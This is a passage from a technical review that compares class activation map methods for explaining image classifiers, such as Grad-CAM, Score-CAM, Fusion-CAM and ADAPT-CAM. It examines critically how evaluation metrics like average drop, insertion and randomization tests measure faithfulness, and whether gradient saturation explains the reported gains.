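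Grad-CAM++ still uses gradients and does not address saturation, yet it achieves about five sixths of Score-CAM's improvement over Grad-CAM on both networks. Unlike Grad-CAM, it ignores negative derivatives, so no channel can subtract heat. Score-CAM's weights are also always positive if the software applies a softmax across the channels. Much of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out the evidence against the class, which makes the map cover more of the image. This can't fully explain the improvement on VGG-16, where Score-CAM's maps contain less heat than Grad-CAM++'s but still have a lower average drop.

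Grad-CAM's result on VGG-16 is suspiciously poor. It scored 19.6% on insertion, well below the 35.7% of Fake-CAM, whose map barely ranks the pixels. With random channel weights on VGG-16, Cai got an average drop of 72.4%, not much worse than Grad-CAM's 66.4% here. In Cai's own test, Grad-CAM's average drop was only 22.7%. Score-CAM's 40-point lead is probably over unusually bad Grad-CAM maps.

ADCC keeps Fake-CAM from ranking first, but it doesn't measure faithfulness either. A network might recognize a beach from the whole scene, in which case a faithful map would cover the whole scene and score worse on complexity. Coherency measures only a method's stability, and Fake-CAM scores 100% on it. Weighting the three parts equally is a convention, and the ranking on the ResNeXt networks depends on it.

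### Overlap with the object

Draelos and Carin argue against ever judging an explanation by its overlap with an object's outline, because a correct map of a network that recognizes trains by the tracks would overlap little with the train.

Their own results support the argument. They measured the average overlap on PASCAL VOC 2012 using their versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, for which HiResCAM is exact and Grad-CAM isn't, with the best threshold for each method, class and network.

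| Network | Grad-CAM (%) | HiResCAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 version | 31.8 | 29.1 |
| DenseNet-121 version | 29.4 | 28.9 |

Grad-CAM, the less accurate method, had higher overall overlap than HiResCAM on both networks. The difference was largest for sofas on ResNet-34, at 36.3% to 28.3%. HiResCAM had higher overlap for some classes, such as birds on DenseNet-121, at 31.4% to 25.4%.

Draelos and Carin suggest using overlap to evaluate the network instead of the map. If a proof guarantees that the map is faithful, low overlap means that the network relies on the background. HiResCAM's low overlap suggests that these two networks did so to some extent.

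They also write that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful. A general guarantee requires a proof, but an experiment can show that a method is unfaithful. The test on a VGG-16 with a masked head showed this for every method that uses one weight per channel. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM nearly disappeared on that test, which had a known answer.

### Randomizing the network

In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained parameters with random values, or training the network on random labels, and checking whether the explanations change. A map that still looks convincing can't depend much on what the network learned. This test needs no outlines or masked images. According to Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM passes, but Guided Grad-CAM and gradient times input fail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by a sharper map of pixel gradients, while gradient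 times input multiplies the pixel gradients by the image itself. Draelos and Carin expect HiResCAM to avoid the problem with gradient times input because HiResCAM never multiplies by the raw image.

Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes as well, so the check doesn't separate the two approaches.

Passing the randomization test shows only that a map depends on the parameters, not that it depends on them correctly. Suppose a method squares the class weights in the GAP-linear example, so that 2 and −1 become 4 and 1. Randomizing the weights would change the map, so the method would pass. But the map would show the bottom right cell as evidence for the class, even though that cell lowers the class score. Grad-CAM also passes, although it highlights regions that a network can't use.

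The result also depends on which part of the network researchers randomize. Randomizing the convolutional layers changes Eigen-CAM's map, as it does DiffCAM's, but randomizing only the classifier changes neither.

### Recent methods

#### ShapleyCAM

Cai's 2025 tests of ShapleyCAM covered 12 networks and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but they left out gradient-free methods because Score-CAM alone would have taken more than 32 hours on ResNet-50. The tests therefore can't show whether gradient-free maps are more faithful.

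Of the 12 networks, eight were convolutional and four were Swin Transformers. At the layer before pooling, ShapleyCAM had the highest ADCC on seven of the eight convolutional networks, and a variant of it had the highest on VGG-16. ShapleyCAM led Grad-CAM by between 0.06 and 0.15 points on all eight. On the transformers, the results depended heavily on the layer. At an earlier layer of the smallest transformer, Grad-CAM's ADCC was 29.0%, compared with 46.5% for random channel weights.

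Cai also found a flaw in LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ that none of the measures detected. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Cai generated maps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid class to which ResNet-18 assigned the lowest probability. Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing, but LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ still highlighted the animals. Such methods can score well on average drop because the tests normally use maps for the predicted class, which is usually the most prominent object in the picture.

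#### Fusion-CAM

Dekdegue and colleagues combine a gradient-based map with a gradient-free one, on the view that Grad-CAM is precise but incomplete and Score-CAM complete but blurry. Fusion-CAM, published in March 2026, works as follows:

1. It computes both maps and sets the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM values to zero.
2. It masks the image with each map, subtracts the class output for a black image from the result, and uses the difference as that map's weight in a sum.
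3. It weights the sum and the Score-CAM map in the same way, which gives two maps $L_1$ and $L_2$.
4. It merges them pixel by pixel according to their similarity, $s = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$:

$$L = s\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1-s)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}$$

If the two values are 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.6 and the merged value is 0.82, above their average of 0.7. The merged value can never fall below the average, so the rule is biased towards higher heat values.

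On ResNet-50, Fusion-CAM had an average drop of 13.3% and an average increase of 42.3%, better than either Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, the two methods it combines. But adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps without the other steps reduced the average drop to 18.0%, compared with 20.1% for Score-CAM alone. Adding maps widens the highlighted area, which lowers the average drop. The weights in steps 2 and 3 also come from nearly the same test used to calculate average drop.

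The advantage is much smaller on insertion minus deletion, which brightness doesn't affect. Fusion-CAM scored 47.9 and Group-CAM, a faster method related to Score-CAM, scored 47.6. XGrad-CAM scored 46.2, ahead of Score-CAM at 43.8 and Grad-CAM at 43.0. Fusion-CAM took 4.2 seconds per image, about 150 times as long as Grad-CAM.

#### Input Adaptive CAM

Input Adaptive CAM, or ADAPT-CAM, which Sahar and colleagues published in November 2026, uses only gradients but selects among them. A channel gets a large weight if its gradient is positive and strong, if second derivatives suggest that the gradient is stable, and if its feature map contrasts with its local surroundings. The method then ranks the channels and multiplies the weight of the channel at rank $r$ by

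$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r-1}{K}\Big)$$

The software sets $K$ separately for each image, at the rank where further channels start to add little. In a check on 200 images, $K$ averaged 58 of the 1,024 channels in DenseNet-121 and 219 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50.

| Method | DenseNet-121: average drop (%) | DenseNet-121: insertion | DenseNet-121: deletion | ResNet-50: average drop (%) | ResNet-50: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion |
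|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 52.8 | 0.517 | 0.097 | 54.1 | 0.508 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 38.9 | 0.578 | 0.094 | 41.2 | 0.506 | 0.122 |
| Score-CAM | 41.8 | 0.471 | 0.233 | 48.9 | 0.523 | 0.116 |
| ADAPT-CAM | 16.8 | 0.582 | 0.089 | 19.1 | 0.530 | 0.084 |

ADAPT-CAM's average drop is less than half that of every other method here, including Score-CAM, so a low average drop doesn't require giving up gradients. Its insertion scores beat the next-best methods by 0.004 and 0.007, which is less than the standard error of about 0.012. It seems to rank the pixels about as well as the best of the other methods but leave more of the important ones bright.

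Both networks have a GAP-linear head, so the classifier's weights are already exact and adjusting them for local contrast can't make them more accurate. A 35-point improvement on such networks is a reason to doubt that average drop measures faithfulness to the score. However, ADAPT-CAM starts from the gradient of the probability, which adds a contrast with other classes.

Sahar and colleagues removed or altered one component at a time on 250 images with DenseNet-121. The average drop rose from 10.9% to 17.5% without the second derivatives and to 18.5% without local contrast. All ten variants stayed far below Grad-CAM's 52.8% in the main test. Every variant kept the ReLU on the gradients, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from ignoring negative evidence.

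### Whether saturation explains the gains

One could test whether saturation explains Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM by freezing a network's convolutional layers and training two heads on them, one GAP-linear and one with hidden layers. The feature maps would be identical, but only the second head could saturate the class score. If the lead were the same with both heads, saturation couldn't be the cause.

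None of these papers did this, but three tested networks with different heads. The table shows how many points lower Score-CAM's average drop was than Grad-CAM's.

| Test by | VGG-16, hidden layers | ResNet-50, GAP-linear | MobileNet, GAP-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | 40.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Jung and Oh | 3.7 | 1.0 | – |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 0.9 | 6.2 | 17.0 |

The first two tests show a larger lead on VGG-16, as expected if saturation mattered. Dekdegue and colleagues found the opposite, although they cite saturation as one reason gradient-based maps are incomplete. Their MobileNet figure is less certain than the others because the reported average increases are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of only about 100 images.

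The 24-point lead on ResNet-50 is hard to attribute to saturation, because that network's class score can't saturate at the layer before the pooling. VGG-16 also differs from ResNet-50 outside the head, since it has no skip connections and its last feature maps have a finer grid. Its head also treats positions differently.

LIFT-CAM is a better comparison than Score-CAM because it replaces derivatives with finite changes and does not alter the image. Jung and Oh tested it on ImageNet and on two datasets with more crowded images, PASCAL VOC and COCO. The figures are average drops in per cent.

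| Dataset | VGG-16: Grad-CAM | VGG-16: LIFT-CAM | ResNet-50: Grad-CAM | ResNet-50: LIFT-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.9 | 29.2 | 15.8 | 13.2 |
| PASCAL VOC | 30.7 | 17.2 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| COCO | 30.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 14.0 |

On ImageNet, LIFT-CAM gained about as much on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16, even though ResNet-50 had no saturation to correct. On the other two datasets, it gained 12 to 14 points on VGG-16 and 3 to 5 on ResNet-50. This larger gain on VGG-16 is the clearest sign in these results that a deeper head makes gradients less reliable, at least for crowded images.

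Even so, LIFT-CAM's gain over Grad-CAM may have causes other than correcting saturated gradients. LIFT-CAM also ignores cells with zero activation, which Grad-CAM includes in its average, and it counts the size of the activations twice. In the ten ImageNet samples with VGG-16, XGrad-CAM reduced the average drop from Grad-CAM's 32.1% to 30.5% by averaging the same gradients differently, while LIFT-CAM reached 27.9%. So more than a third of LIFT-CAM's gain was possible without correcting any saturated gradient.
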